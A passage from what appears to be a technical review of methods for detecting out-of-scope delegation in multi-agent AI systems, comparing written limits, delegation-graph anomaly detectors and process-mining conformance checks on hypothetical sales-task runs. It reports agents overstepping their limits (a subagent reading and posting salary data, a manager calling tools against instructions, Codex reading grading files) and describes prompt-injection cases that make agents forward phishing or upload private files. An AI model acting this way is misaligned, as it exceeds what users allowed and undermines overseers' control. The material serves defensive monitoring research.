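Suppose an orchestrator has a ceiling of 1 and has used none of it. Muruaga's default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handoff, so a subagent gets 0.7, which is enough to open the shared document but not the customer record. If the subagent opens the document and then starts its own subagent, the new ceiling is 0.49, of which 0.40 is already used. The remaining 0.09 isn't enough even for the calendar entry.

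Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows along such a chain. The proof holds for any scores the operator chooses, so if the operator scores the pay table too low, the guarantee remains true but protects very little. The proof also covers only a single chain. If twenty subagents start side by side, each could use the full remainder unless the gateway keeps one running total for all of them.

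None of the six ceilings directly limits the number of subagents. An orchestrator with a maximum depth of 1 could start hundreds of them before it ran out of computing budget. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate cap on how many run at once, partly because subagents can keep running after their orchestrator stops. Claude Code has such a cap, set at twenty.

### Limits written as instructions

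Operators can also put limits in the orchestrator's instructions. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues for explicit ground rules on when and how to delegate, mainly to keep unnecessary material out of the orchestrator's context. Garg describes the work as exploratory and based on one incident.

*Agent Patterns*, a community guide on skills.sh, suggests starting with two or three agents. It lists using five or more for a small task as a common mistake, because the coordination overhead outweighs the benefit. The guide doesn't report any measurements.

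All four sales runs use three or four subagents, so a limit of "fewer than five" would flag none of them. A maximum of three would flag B and C, the same runs flagged by the handoff counter, which did no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a sensible limit also depends on the model.

Such advice can go out of date quickly. The same guide says subagents can't start their own subagents, but Claude Code now allows three layers.

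Muruaga argues that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" isn't a security control, because the model can ignore it or an attacker can override it. A written limit on the number of subagents can still be a baseline for detection, because a program can count the subagents in the log and compare the total with the limit, whether or not the orchestrator followed it.

### A limit for the sales task

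Here are two ways an operator might write a limit for the request to summarise fourth-quarter sales:

- **By tool class:** Subagents may read files and write documents. They may not send messages or start other subagents.
- **By resource:** Subagents may read files in the fourth-quarter sales folder and write one new summary document. Only the user may receive the result. Subagents may not start other subagents.

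Suppose the pay table is in a different folder, and the replacement file in run B is in the sales folder.

| Run | Within scope? | Limit by tool class | Limit by resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| B | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| C | No | Fail, when WRITE starts a subagent | Fail, at PAY |
| D | No | Pass | Fail, at READ |

Neither limit raises a false alarm. The tool-class limit catches one of the two drifted runs, and only after the PAY subagent has read the salaries. The resource limit catches both, and can do so before any agent opens the pay table.

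But a perfect limit is easy to write after seeing all four runs. If the operator had named the original sales file instead of its folder, run B would have failed. The resource limit would also block a search of customer records, even if the summary needed one.

Ibrahim and Li favour limits on resources because agents can combine tools in too many ways for anyone to list every permitted action. They suggest reusing the permissions an organisation already has, so that an assistant inherits its user's access to documents. This saves work, but it wouldn't catch run D if the user has access to the pay table.

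Neither version detects that run C skipped CHECK. *AGENTCAP*'s policy language can make one action a prerequisite for another, so an operator could require a check before delivery. But a run that skipped the check and never delivered anything would still pass.

### Accuracy and cost

Muruaga used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, to test written limits. The test inserted a malicious tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The limits stopped every attempt to steal data. Attempts to manipulate records or schedules succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5% without limits.

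Of the 609 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14 of them, the malicious call belonged to the same class of action as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar event when the task also involved writing. The same weakness lets run D pass the tool-class limit. In the other four, no rule prohibited reading something and then deleting it.

On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing a single rule that forbade a combination of actions raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

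The limits also blocked legitimate work. On AgentDojo, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, or 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some actions. These drops suggest that false alarms were common enough to matter, but they don't give a false positive rate, since a blocked call doesn't always make a task fail.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar trade-off. With GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, their system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 33.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell by 7.2 percentage points. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and did not change the policies once testing began. An operator at a company would have to write the policy without knowing what users will later ask for.

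One advantage of written policies is that software can check them for mistakes before any agent runs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analyser found that no agent could delete a customer under one customer-service policy, because its rules required and prohibited the same thing.

### Requests that leave the limit unstated

Users rarely write limits like these. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets". The user has stated a goal, but not whether the agent may close tickets, email customers, look up their accounts or hand a batch to a subagent. Standard permissions don't supply these limits either. For example, "files.read" lets an agent read files but doesn't specify the purpose, which documents are relevant or who may receive the contents.

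Someone therefore has to infer the limit. An organisation can write a standing limit for all ticket work, but it will be too wide for some requests and too narrow for others. A model can derive a limit from each request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that the wording may be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's experiments give some idea of how much automatically inferred limits can interfere with ordinary tasks. They compared their hand-written policies with those of Progent, a system in which GPT-4o generated the policies during the run. Both sets of policies allowed about the same share of attacks, but the agent completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks with the hand-written policies and 68.0% with the generated ones. The generated policies often allowed only the values GPT-4o had predicted from the request, so they blocked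 legitimate calls that used other values. In run B, a policy like that might allow the original sales file and block its replacement.

### Permission and relevance

Muruaga separates whether an agent may do something from whether doing it is relevant to the task. The user or operator declares in advance the task's objective, the resources and actions it should involve, and any resources it must avoid. To judge relevance, the system checks each call against those lists, not against the meaning of the objective. In practice, the lists act as a second, narrower set of permissions.

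Checking an agent against written limits can show that it had permission for each step, but not that the step had anything to do with the user's request. Suppose the orchestrator in the sales task tells a subagent to rank the sales staff for redundancy, using only the files in the fourth-quarter folder. The subagent reads permitted files, writes to the permitted document and starts no other agents. It passes the limit by tool class and the limit by resource, although the user never asked for a redundancy ranking. Patil describes the same problem with an agent that is allowed to query citizens' records to decide who is eligible for benefits. If the agent uses those queries for demographic profiling, every call is still on the permitted list. A monthly report that gradually takes in more data also passes, as long as each new source falls within the written limit.

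## Anomalies in the graph of delegated tasks

A written limit covers only what its author thought of. Another way to find drifted delegation is to compare the shape of a whole run with that of earlier runs. This shape includes how many subagents the run had and which agents started them. A *delegation graph* represents it with agents or subtasks as nodes and handoffs as directed edges.

### From trace to graph

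Tracing data already contains much of what a program needs to draw the graph. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, use six fields from each span: identifiers for the trace, the span and its parent, the name of the operation, its input and its output. A program can build a delegation graph from such spans as follows:

1. It collects every span of the run, using delegation identifiers to join separate traces if the log has them.
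2. It creates a node for each agent and attaches the agent's role.
3. It draws an edge from each agent to every subagent that agent started.
4. It adds nodes for tools, with an edge from each agent to the tools it called.
5. It attaches the instruction, permissions and result to each handoff, if the log holds them.
6. It merges nodes where the analyst wants to compare roles. Two READ subagents can become a single READ node, with an edge that counts two handoffs.

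The last step determines whether the graph can contain cycles. If every subagent keeps its own node, the handoffs form a tree, which has no cycles, because only one agent started each subagent. If subagents with the same role are merged into one node, a cycle can appear, for example when a WRITE subagent starts a READ subagent that starts another WRITE subagent.

Some edges are harder to obtain than others. Zhao (2026) notes in *GRADE* that a trace shows which agents acted and in what order, but not which earlier results each step relied on. An analyst has to find those links in records of file and database access, add more logging, or assume them. In run C, showing that the salary figures passed from PAY into the post would take more evidence than showing what started the posting subagent.

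### Scoring the four runs

The table below gives some common features of a delegation graph for the four sales runs. Subagents with the same role count as one node for repeated edges, new links and cycles.

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subagents | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Greatest depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Most subagents started by one agent (branching) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
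| Repeated edges | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Links that run A lacks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cycles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like the earlier handoff counter, the number of subagents can't distinguish run B from run C, but depth can, and so can the new edges from the orchestrator to PAY and from WRITE to POST. Run D matches run A in every row. Adding a node for each file would reveal the difference between them, since READ would then have an edge to the pay table, but the replacement sales file in run B would also appear as a new node.

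A detector can combine these features into one score by measuring how far a run is from past runs. Suppose the baseline contains ten trusted runs, eight like A and two like B, and the detector uses only the number of subagents and the depth. The average trusted run has 3.2 subagents and a depth of 1, so the distance from the average is:

distance = √((subagents − 3.2)² + (depth − 1)²)

The detector could also measure the distance to the nearest trusted run.

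| Run | Distance from the average | Distance from the nearest trusted run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 1.28 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 |

If the detector flags any run farther than the most distant trusted run, the two versions' thresholds are 0.8 and 0, and both versions flag only run C. If the baseline did not include the two runs like B, both would also flag run B. Neither version can flag run D, because its distances are the same as run A's.

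Real detectors use more features and usually rescale them so that a feature with large values, such as the number of tokens, does not hide a small but important change in depth.

### Comparing the run with the system's design

An operator who has no past runs can compare the graph with the links the system's design allows. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent: Graph-based Anomaly Detection*, take this approach. (Patil's SentinelAgent, which checks chains of delegation tokens, is a later system by a different author.)

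Before any run, the software reads the system's configuration and draws a static graph of every permitted link: which agents may contact which others, and which tools each may call. During a run it draws a second graph of what the agents actually do. It then looks for problems at three levels:

- **Nodes:** An agent steps outside its role, or a tool returns something it shouldn't.
- **Edges:** A message carries a planted instruction, or changes the task without authorisation.
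- **Paths:** A chain of steps matches a known attack, even if each step looks harmless.

Language models do much of the inspection. One checks agents for jailbreaks and invented tool calls, and another tool checks whether messages between agents have strayed from the task. A language model uses the configuration to draft a catalogue of normal and abnormal behavior, which security experts correct. When a path matches an attack in the catalogue, the system checks the path's nodes and edges again with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

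He and colleagues considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a possible attack, but expected too many false alarms. They look for specific abnormal paths instead, so someone has to anticipate those paths.

For the sales task, the static graph might let the orchestrator start READ, WRITE and CHECK subagents, but not let subagents start others. Run B would pass, and run C would fail at PAY. Run D would pass the structural check, so the language model would have to detect the instruction to open the pay table.

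The evidence for the system consists of two case studies. The first is an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming messages, another summarises the important ones and a third answers the rest. In one attack, an email persuades the answering agent to forward a phishing notice to someone else. In the other, a sender asks what the user is doing, and the agent checks the calendar and replies that the user is having dinner with their wife.

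He and colleagues acknowledge that both attacks follow the same paths as legitimate replies. They list the step from the sorting agent to the answering agent as a deviation, although ordinary automatic replies include it too. As in run D, the useful evidence was in the content: the instructions in the email, the recipient's address and the request for calendar details.

The second case uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. A user asks it to open a text file and process the contents. The file contains a claim that it can only be read by running it as a script, and seems to include a made-up exchange in which the user agrees to this. The orchestrator tells another agent to run the script, which uploads a private settings file to an outside server.

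These cases show that an inspector with suitable rules can recognise some attacks and trace them through several agents, but not how often it would do so in normal use. He et al. produced the attack traces themselves and identified the dangerous paths in the same systems. They don't report recall on a larger set of attacks or a false positive rate on legitimate runs.

### Learning from labeled runs

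Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report error rates in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They built a stock market assistant with three agents and nine tools, then ran 525 user prompts with every combination of three system prompt styles and three language models, for a total of 4,725 runs. The paper gives the total as 4,275, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs also add up to 4,725, so two digits in the printed total appear to be swapped. A research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools provided another 894 runs.

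A run counted as anomalous if it met any of three conditions:

- **Drift:** It departed from the path that an expert expected for that prompt.
- **Cycle:** It used any agent or tool more than once.
- **Error:** One of its spans recorded an error.

Under these rules, run B is anomalous because it uses READ twice and departs from the expected path. Run D counts as normal if the expert's path lists only the agents and tools. This definition of "drift" therefore includes some runs without delegation drift and can exclude some that have it.

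Pathak and colleagues gave each detector 16 features covering tokens, timing, prompts, the model used and the path. The path features included the number of steps, agents and tools, and the length of the delegation chain. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on runs labeled normal or anomalous. SVDD learned a boundary around normal runs and flagged anything outside it. K-means grouped unlabeled runs and treated small or sparse groups as anomalous.

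The paper doesn't list false positive rates, but the precision, recall and number of anomalies it reports are enough to calculate them. The table adds a detector that flags every run as anomalous.

| Detector | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research | False positive rate, stock market | False positive rate, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "anomalous" | 62% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 98% | 95% | 0.4% | 12% |
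| SVDD | 96% | 90% | 3% | 24% |
| K-means | 85% | 83% | 31% | 14% |

The detectors clearly beat the trivial rule, but their accuracies depend on the share of runs that were anomalous, which was almost two-thirds in the test set. If only one run in a hundred were anomalous, SVDD's error rates on the stock market assistant would give about 96 correct alarms and 330 false ones in 10,000 runs. Its error rates on the research assistant would give about 98 correct alarms and 2,400 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 26 would be correct.

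The high scores are also partly due to how the labels are defined. A run that repeats an agent or tool call is anomalous by definition, and a run with more steps than unique steps has repeated something. Counts of steps, tools and agents were consistently among the most influential features for both XGBoost and SVDD, so the detectors could recover many of the labels by counting.

The misses are more relevant to delegation. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock market runs in the test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three more. Some of the missed runs drifted along short paths without repeating a step or causing an error, so their features looked normal. An orchestrator that sends one subagent to the wrong place without causing an error would produce a similar run, but Pathak and colleagues don't report recall separately for this kind of drift.

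### Loops

Repetition alone is a poor sign of trouble. George and colleagues, from the same IBM research group, distinguish productive cycles, where each repetition makes progress, from *bad cycles*, where repetition adds nothing. They ran a similar stock market assistant 1,575 times and found bad cycles in 57 runs, or 3.6%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 96% accurate, so precision and recall are more informative than accuracy.

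Their simplest method counts how often each edge occurs in a run. If w is the count for one edge, μ is the average count and σ is the standard deviation, the method flags the run when any edge satisfies:

w > μ + mσ

The multiplier m sets how sensitive the method is, and 1.4 gave the best results. With subagents merged by role, run B has two handoffs to READ and one each to WRITE and CHECK. The average is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the threshold is 1.99. The two handoffs to READ just exceed it, so the method flags run B, which is legitimate. In runs A, C and D every edge occurs once, so the method flags none of them and misses both drifted runs.

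George and colleagues also tried looking for repeated sequences of calls and for similar outputs from steps with the same parent. A hybrid method first searched for repeated sequences, then compared outputs to confirm them. F1 in the table combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge counts | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
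| Repeated sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Edge counts produced 525 false alarms and missed 32 of the 57 bad cycles. An assistant comparing five companies might correctly call the same price tool five times, and the graph doesn't show whether each call returned something new. Comparing outputs helps, but also caused false alarms when the assistant retrieved daily price data. The text comparison could score two companies' lists of numbers as almost identical even when the prices were very different.

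The hybrid method did much better than either of its parts, but its thresholds were chosen to work best on these same runs, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new system. A bad cycle also usually wastes resources while staying within the task, so even a perfect loop detector would miss most delegation drift.

### Larger graph detectors

By 2026, researchers had begun to train neural networks on whole graphs. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each step of a run as a node, with edges for order, delegation, data flow and messages between agents. One network encodes the steps themselves and another encodes how they connect. Together they turn the graph into a list of numbers, z(G).

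Skynet trains only on benign runs, but it also makes altered copies of them. Each copy breaks one regularity. For example, a delegation crosses the usual boundary between roles, data comes from an unexpected source, a handoff never returns, or an agent keeps retrying. The networks learn to place these copies far from the originals. Skynet then groups the benign runs around 150 centres, c₁ to c₁₅₀, and scores a new run by its squared distance from the nearest one:

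S(G) = min over k of ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²

Because it has many centres, the detector can accept several different kinds of normal run, much as run B got a score of zero based on its distance to the nearest trusted run. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 centres with one, recall fell from 95% to 66%, while the false positive rate did not change.

In the main test, Skynet detected 89% of 808 attacks and failures at a false positive rate of 0.89%. It detected only 74% of the attacks that planted instructions in material the agent read, because those runs looked most like benign ones.

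The reported result is strong, but the benign and anomalous runs came from different collections. The benign runs were text games and simulated shopping tasks, which don't require subagents, while the anomalous runs came from three other benchmarks. One of those benchmarks shares some tasks with the benign set, but a detector could still do well by identifying which collection a run came from. A better test would use legitimate and drifted runs of the same tasks.

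In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to this by finding normal and faulty steps in the same runs. They collected 5,200 traces of agent teams, powered by five different models, solving escape-room puzzles in which software can check every step, and tested 25 detectors on a subset. Graph detectors trained only on normal steps had AUROCs from 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.70. XGBoost, trained on labeled examples of both normal and faulty steps, reached 0.88. The detectors had the most trouble with the steps most like deciding what to delegate, which were decisions about which puzzle to tackle next, with an average AUROC of 0.51.

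A graph detector can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the graph's structure. For example, failing runs may be longer, and many graph features grow with length. Zhao tested this with graphs that linked each step to the earlier steps it relied on. Zhao rewired them to change which earlier steps each step was linked to, but not how many. Across six collections of runs, the real links predicted failure no better than the rewired ones once Zhao corrected for multiple tests. The result covers only a few summary features and one simple model, and the links were not handoffs, but the same control would be useful for delegation graphs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found in one comparison that a count of steps outscored both a cycle detector and a graph detector.

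### Failure labels and scope labels

Most of these detectors are trained or tested on something other than scope. The *MAADBench* labels mark wrong steps. *AgentTether* (2026) trains on 21,143 successful runs to find where an agent failed, and *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its defence with graph detectors that look for harmful agents. An agent that carried out an out-of-scope instruction without error could appear successful and harmless by all these measures.

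*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it is designed to block actions that the user's request did not authorise. It learns from graphs of past legitimate runs, which record where each value in a tool call came from. It uses a language model to compare an action with the user's request only when the graphs and a list of trusted values are not enough to decide whether to allow it. On two benchmarks, it blocked 94% of successful prompt injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. However, the tests cover attacks on agents that call tools, not tasks that widen as one agent delegates to another.

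In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) looked for activity unrelated to the task in live runs of Codex. They recorded what the agent and all the programs it started did on the machine, then drew each run as a star, with the run at the centre and edges to the commands, files and hosts it used. They found unrelated activity in 18% of the tasks where all three attempts passed the tests. In 7%, the agent read the files used for grading.

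A star like this could distinguish run D from run A if the pay table were a local file. But the star has no edges between agents, so in run C it wouldn't show that WRITE had started the posting subagent. An operator would need to combine it with a delegation graph to find out which handoff went wrong.

Xu and colleagues labelled the loss of user-set limits on agents' authority in real multi-agent runs. Software checked whether an agent took an action the user had reserved, and a language model identified the first handoff at which the user's restriction weakened or disappeared. They used these labels to compare ways of organising agents but did not use them to test a graph detector.

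Their results suggest that such a test would be difficult for a detector that relied only on the graph's shape. Reserved actions occurred in only 0.7% of tasks in networks of peers, far below the rate under supervisors, so the arrangement of agents clearly affects the risk. But even with three levels of supervisors, about four runs in five contained no such action. All the three-level runs had the same planned hierarchy, so a detector that used only its depth would have to flag all of them or none.

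## Comparing traces with a process model

The graph features tried on the four sales runs count what happened, so none of them shows that run C skipped CHECK and DELIVER. To detect a missing step, a detector needs a description of which steps a run should contain and in what order. *Process mining* is a set of methods, used mostly for business and manufacturing processes, that derive such descriptions from records and compare new records with them. The comparison, called *conformance checking*, measures how far a trace departs from a *process model*, which here means a description of the permitted or usual order of steps, not a language model.

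### Event logs and discovery

Process mining starts from an *event log*, a table in which every event has at least a *case* identifier, an *activity* name and a time. For agents, one case is usually one run, and the activity is a label such as READ or CHECK. Grouping events into the right case is hard without the delegation identifiers described earlier.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) defines an event log for agents that existing process-mining software can read. The log has separate event types for a user's prompt, an agent starting or finishing, a call to a language model, a tool call and a handoff to another agent. Each conversation is one case, which assumes that the user doesn't change the subject partway through.

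Software can then *discover* a process model from past runs. The simplest method counts how often one activity directly follows another. For the ten trusted runs used earlier (eight like run A, two like run B), the counts are:

| Pair of activities | Count |
|---|---|
| PLAN, then READ | 10 |
| READ, then READ | 2 |
| READ, then WRITE | 10 |
| WRITE, then CHECK | 10 |
| CHECK, then DELIVER | 10 |

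As a graph, this is a straight line with a loop at READ. The loop would accept fifty READ subagents, although no trusted run had more than two. Other algorithms start from the same graph and look for more structure. The Inductive Miner, which *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) uses on hospital records, repeatedly splits the graph into smaller blocks.

### Token replay and alignments

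*A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) lists three ways to compare a trace with a process model: checking rules, replaying tokens and computing alignments.

Token replay works like moving a counter along a board. If run A is the model, a token starts before PLAN, and each step consumes the token in front of it and produces one behind it. When a step happens with no token waiting, the software adds the missing token and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens left over. With p tokens produced, c consumed, m missing and r remaining, the score is:

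fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

Run A scores 1 and run B scores 0.86. Run C contains two labels that aren't in the model, PAY and POST. If the software skips unknown labels, run C is penalized only for stopping early and scores 0.75, the same score it would get without those two handoffs.

Alignments count both kinds of departure. An alignment pairs the trace with one complete path through the model, using three kinds of move:

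- A *synchronous move* matches a step in the trace with the same step in the model.
- A *log move* is a step in the trace that the model can't match.
- A *model move* is a step the model requires but the trace lacks.

Here is run C aligned with run A, with a dash where one side stands still:

| Trace (run C) | PLAN | READ | PAY | WRITE | POST | – | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model (run A)** | PLAN | READ | – | WRITE | – | CHECK | DELIVER |
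| **Move** | Synchronous | Synchronous | Log | Synchronous | Log | Model | Model |

If each log or model move costs 1 and synchronous moves are free, this alignment costs 4. Other alignments are possible, such as one that matches nothing at all, but software looks for the *optimal* one with the lowest cost. It then converts the cost to a score:

fitness = 1 − cost / (trace length + length of the shortest model path)

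The denominator is the cost of the worst case, in which every step of the trace is a log move and every step of the shortest path is a model move.

| Run | Log moves | Model moves | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 0 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.00 |
| B | Second READ | None | 1 | 1 − 1/11 = 0.91 |
| C | PAY, POST | CHECK, DELIVER | 4 | 1 − 4/10 = 0.60 |
| D | None | None | 0 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.00 |

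Run C gets the lowest score, and its alignment shows the two extra handoffs and the two missing steps. That list is more useful to an investigator than the score. But run D gets a perfect score even though it drifted, and run B loses points for a legitimate retry.

The same mistake also lowers fitness less in a longer run. A 100-step run that matches a 99-step model except for one extra post to a wide channel scores 1 − 1/199, or 0.995. If the alarm threshold is low enough to tolerate a few retries, the post won't trigger the alarm.

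One remedy is to penalize some moves more than others. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, point out that removing some activities from a trace may be harmless while removing others matters a great deal. For the sales task, an operator could assign a very small penalty to an extra READ and a large one to POST. But the operator would then have to decide in advance which handoffs are serious, much as they would when writing a limit on delegation.

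### What the labels reveal

Run D passes because reading salaries has the same label there as reading sales has in run A. If the labels also name the folder, reading the sales file becomes READ-SALES and reading the pay table becomes READ-HR. Aligning run D with run A then takes one log move and one model move, which lowers run D's fitness to 0.80. The table compares three set-ups, the last two of which use the process model discovered from the ten trusted runs, with its loop at READ.

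| Run | Plain labels, run A as model | Plain labels, discovered model | Labels with folders, discovered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Learning from more runs fixed the false alarm on run B, but only the new labels exposed run D. Labels can also be too specific. If each one contained the exact file name, next quarter's sales file would be an unknown activity and every run would look wrong.

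*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) shows how much the choice of activity label matters. The researchers built a calculator in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, with a manager, a calculator agent that had arithmetic tools and an agent for breaking down expressions. They instructed the manager to delegate work and never call tools. They then ran the system 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, labelling each activity with both the agent and the tool it used. In most runs, the manager did arithmetic itself instead of delegating it. If they had labelled activities by tool alone, they could not have distinguished the manager's additions from the calculator agent's.

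Labels also need to mean the same thing throughout a log. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of research on agent logs that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. If one program writes READ when a subagent starts and another writes it when a file opens, an alignment will show differences that come only from the logging.

### Precision

A process model can have perfect fitness simply because it permits everything. *Conformance checking* (2020), a literature review, gives the example of a *flower model*, which allows any activity at any time. A flower model containing all seven labels from the sales runs would give every run, including run C, a fitness of 1.00.

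*Precision* measures how much a process model allows beyond what the log contains. (This is separate from a detector's precision.) One way to calculate it is to compare the next steps the model allows before each step in the log with those that occurred. The flower model allows seven labels at each of run A's five steps. If the log contains only run A, just one of the seven occurs each time, so the model's precision is 5/35, or 0.14. A model that allows only run A's sequence has a precision of 1.

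Agent runs vary so much that standard discovery algorithms tend to produce something close to a flower model. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tried these algorithms on public collections of runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. On ten collections, the Inductive Miner's models had a fitness of 1.00 to two decimal places, but a precision between 0.10 and 0.46. A detector that used one of these models and flagged any run with fitness below 1 would flag almost no runs.

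Cho and colleagues propose a tighter model, which tracks only the last activity and allows only activities that directly followed it in past runs. It is essentially a graph of these pairs, with most one-off pairs removed. On the collections they tested, it rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones, while accepting nearly all the steps in genuine new runs.

Even so, its fitness score predicted which runs would fail at their task no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Failed runs mostly used the same transitions as successful ones. In the customer-service runs, successes and failures produced models with identical structures. Cho and colleagues got AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.94 by adding other features, such as how often a run visited each state and how many errors happened there. Those results are for predicting task failure, not drift.

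Cho and colleagues' measure of fitness is also weak at detecting skipped steps. It is the share of steps the model accepts, and a run may end at any point, so a sales run that stopped after WRITE would score 1.00, compared with 0.75 using an alignment. When they altered real traces, the model detected 90% to 100% of inserted steps, depending on the collection, but 61% to 98% of deleted steps. For someone who mainly wants to know whether a subagent checked the work, alignments or a rule written for that step would be better.

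### What studies of agents have found

Fournier and colleagues were more interested in whether the variation between runs was deliberate than in scoring the runs. They mined a graph from the 290 calculator runs and looked at where it split. At one split, the calculator agent did the division, and then either that agent or the manager did the addition. They wrote the split as a rule and asked a language model to look for support for the rule in the system's code and instructions.

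The language model found the instruction giving the order of operations and concluded that it implied the rule. Fournier and colleagues pointed out that the instruction explained why addition came after division, but not why the manager was doing the addition. An automatic check that accepted the language model's answer would have marked the manager's behavior as intended.

To stop this, they first gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still called some. After they also rewrote the task and the manager's description to prohibit tool use more strictly, only the calculator agent used tools. Mining revealed a problem that the final answers might have hidden.

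*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, in which an orchestrator decides whether users can access a resource. The orchestrator can start one subagent to check whether a user is authorised and another to check whether the user is trusted. Its instructions include the sentence "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted", which could mean rejecting users who fail both checks or users who fail either one.

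David and colleagues asked 100 times about the same user, who was authorised but untrusted. Mining the 98 valid runs produced a model with three nodes: the orchestrator, a choice between the two checking subagents, and a loop back to the orchestrator. Taken literally, this model would also accept a run that consulted only one subagent.

The process model didn't reveal the ambiguity either. David and colleagues had to analyse the text of the orchestrator's final answers to find it. When they grouped the answers by meaning, 58 applied the rule that a user must fail both tests to be rejected, and 37 were refusals. They used this disagreement to suggest clearer instructions, and accuracy rose from 50% to 87% with the language model they chose for the example.

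Process mining can also show whether a change to an agent's instructions altered its behavior. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025) studied a single agent that answers questions from a database of semiconductor companies. The agent can search for an entry, describe an entry or run a query. For each version of the instructions, they asked it 69 questions ten times each, for a total of 690 runs. In runs the agent judged unsuccessful, it was more likely to go from searching to querying without examining what it had found (14%, compared with 9% in successful runs).

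After Dorsch and colleagues added rules about which actions could follow which, these premature queries fell from 10% to 5%. The average F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 on simple questions but fell from 0.20 to 0.16 on the most complex ones. They attributed the drop to the agent following the fixed steps too rigidly, which suggests that forcing unusual tasks into the usual sequence worsens results. The agent had no subagents, so the study is evidence about the method, not about delegation.

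Vu and colleagues at SAP ran the closest test to monitoring delegation. They built a simulated coffee shop with four agents, which handled orders, stock, preparation and customer service. Eighteen practitioners interacted with it and produced 371 runs, some with deliberately induced failures. The graph mined from these runs showed the order agent transferring work to the stock agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times. Conformance checking found that the order agent sometimes didn't calculate the total, and that the preparation agent sometimes didn't estimate how long an order would take.

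When asked which insights were most valuable, 78% of the practitioners chose the variations between runs and 44% chose compliance. Vu and colleagues didn't measure whether the practitioners made better decisions with this information. None of these four studies labels runs as inside or outside the user's scope, so they don't provide recall or false positive rates for delegation drift.

### Mined and written models

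A mined model describes what agents usually do. In the calculator runs, the manager usually broke its instructions, so a model mined from all 290 runs would accept that behavior. Delegating the arithmetic properly might even look like the exception. Fournier and colleagues recognized the problem because they could compare the runs with a written specification.

In *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, Anderson and Reza (2026) check traces against a written model called a *design trace*. A designer lists the spans that must and must not appear. For each listed span, the designer can also specify a maximum duration and which span should have started it, either directly or through intermediate spans. A run conforms if it contains every required span and no prohibited one.

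For the sales task, a design trace could require CHECK and DELIVER, and prohibit PAY and any subagent started by WRITE. Runs A and B would pass, and run C would break all four rules. Run D would also pass, unless the design trace specified which files READ may open.

An alignment counts a step the designer didn't mention, such as an unexpected handoff, as a log move. Comparison with a design trace ignores such a step unless someone has prohibited it. This avoids flagging retries, but it also misses any kind of drift the designer didn't anticipate.

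Anderson and Reza tested the method on ordinary web services, not AI agents. They injected three faults and sent 100,000 requests, of which 81,088 (81.1%) conformed, although the paper gives the conformance rate as 79.9%. They report that the checker identified the faults correctly, but this kind of software is much more regular than agents are, because the same code produces the same spans each time.

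Writing a process model takes effort, and most organisations already have instructions in ordinary prose. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) uses a language model and a compiler to turn such instructions into a graph of permitted steps and branches. A controller then gives the agent one step at a time and checks the result before moving to the next. *COVENANT* is more a method of control than of detection, but its graph is also a process model.

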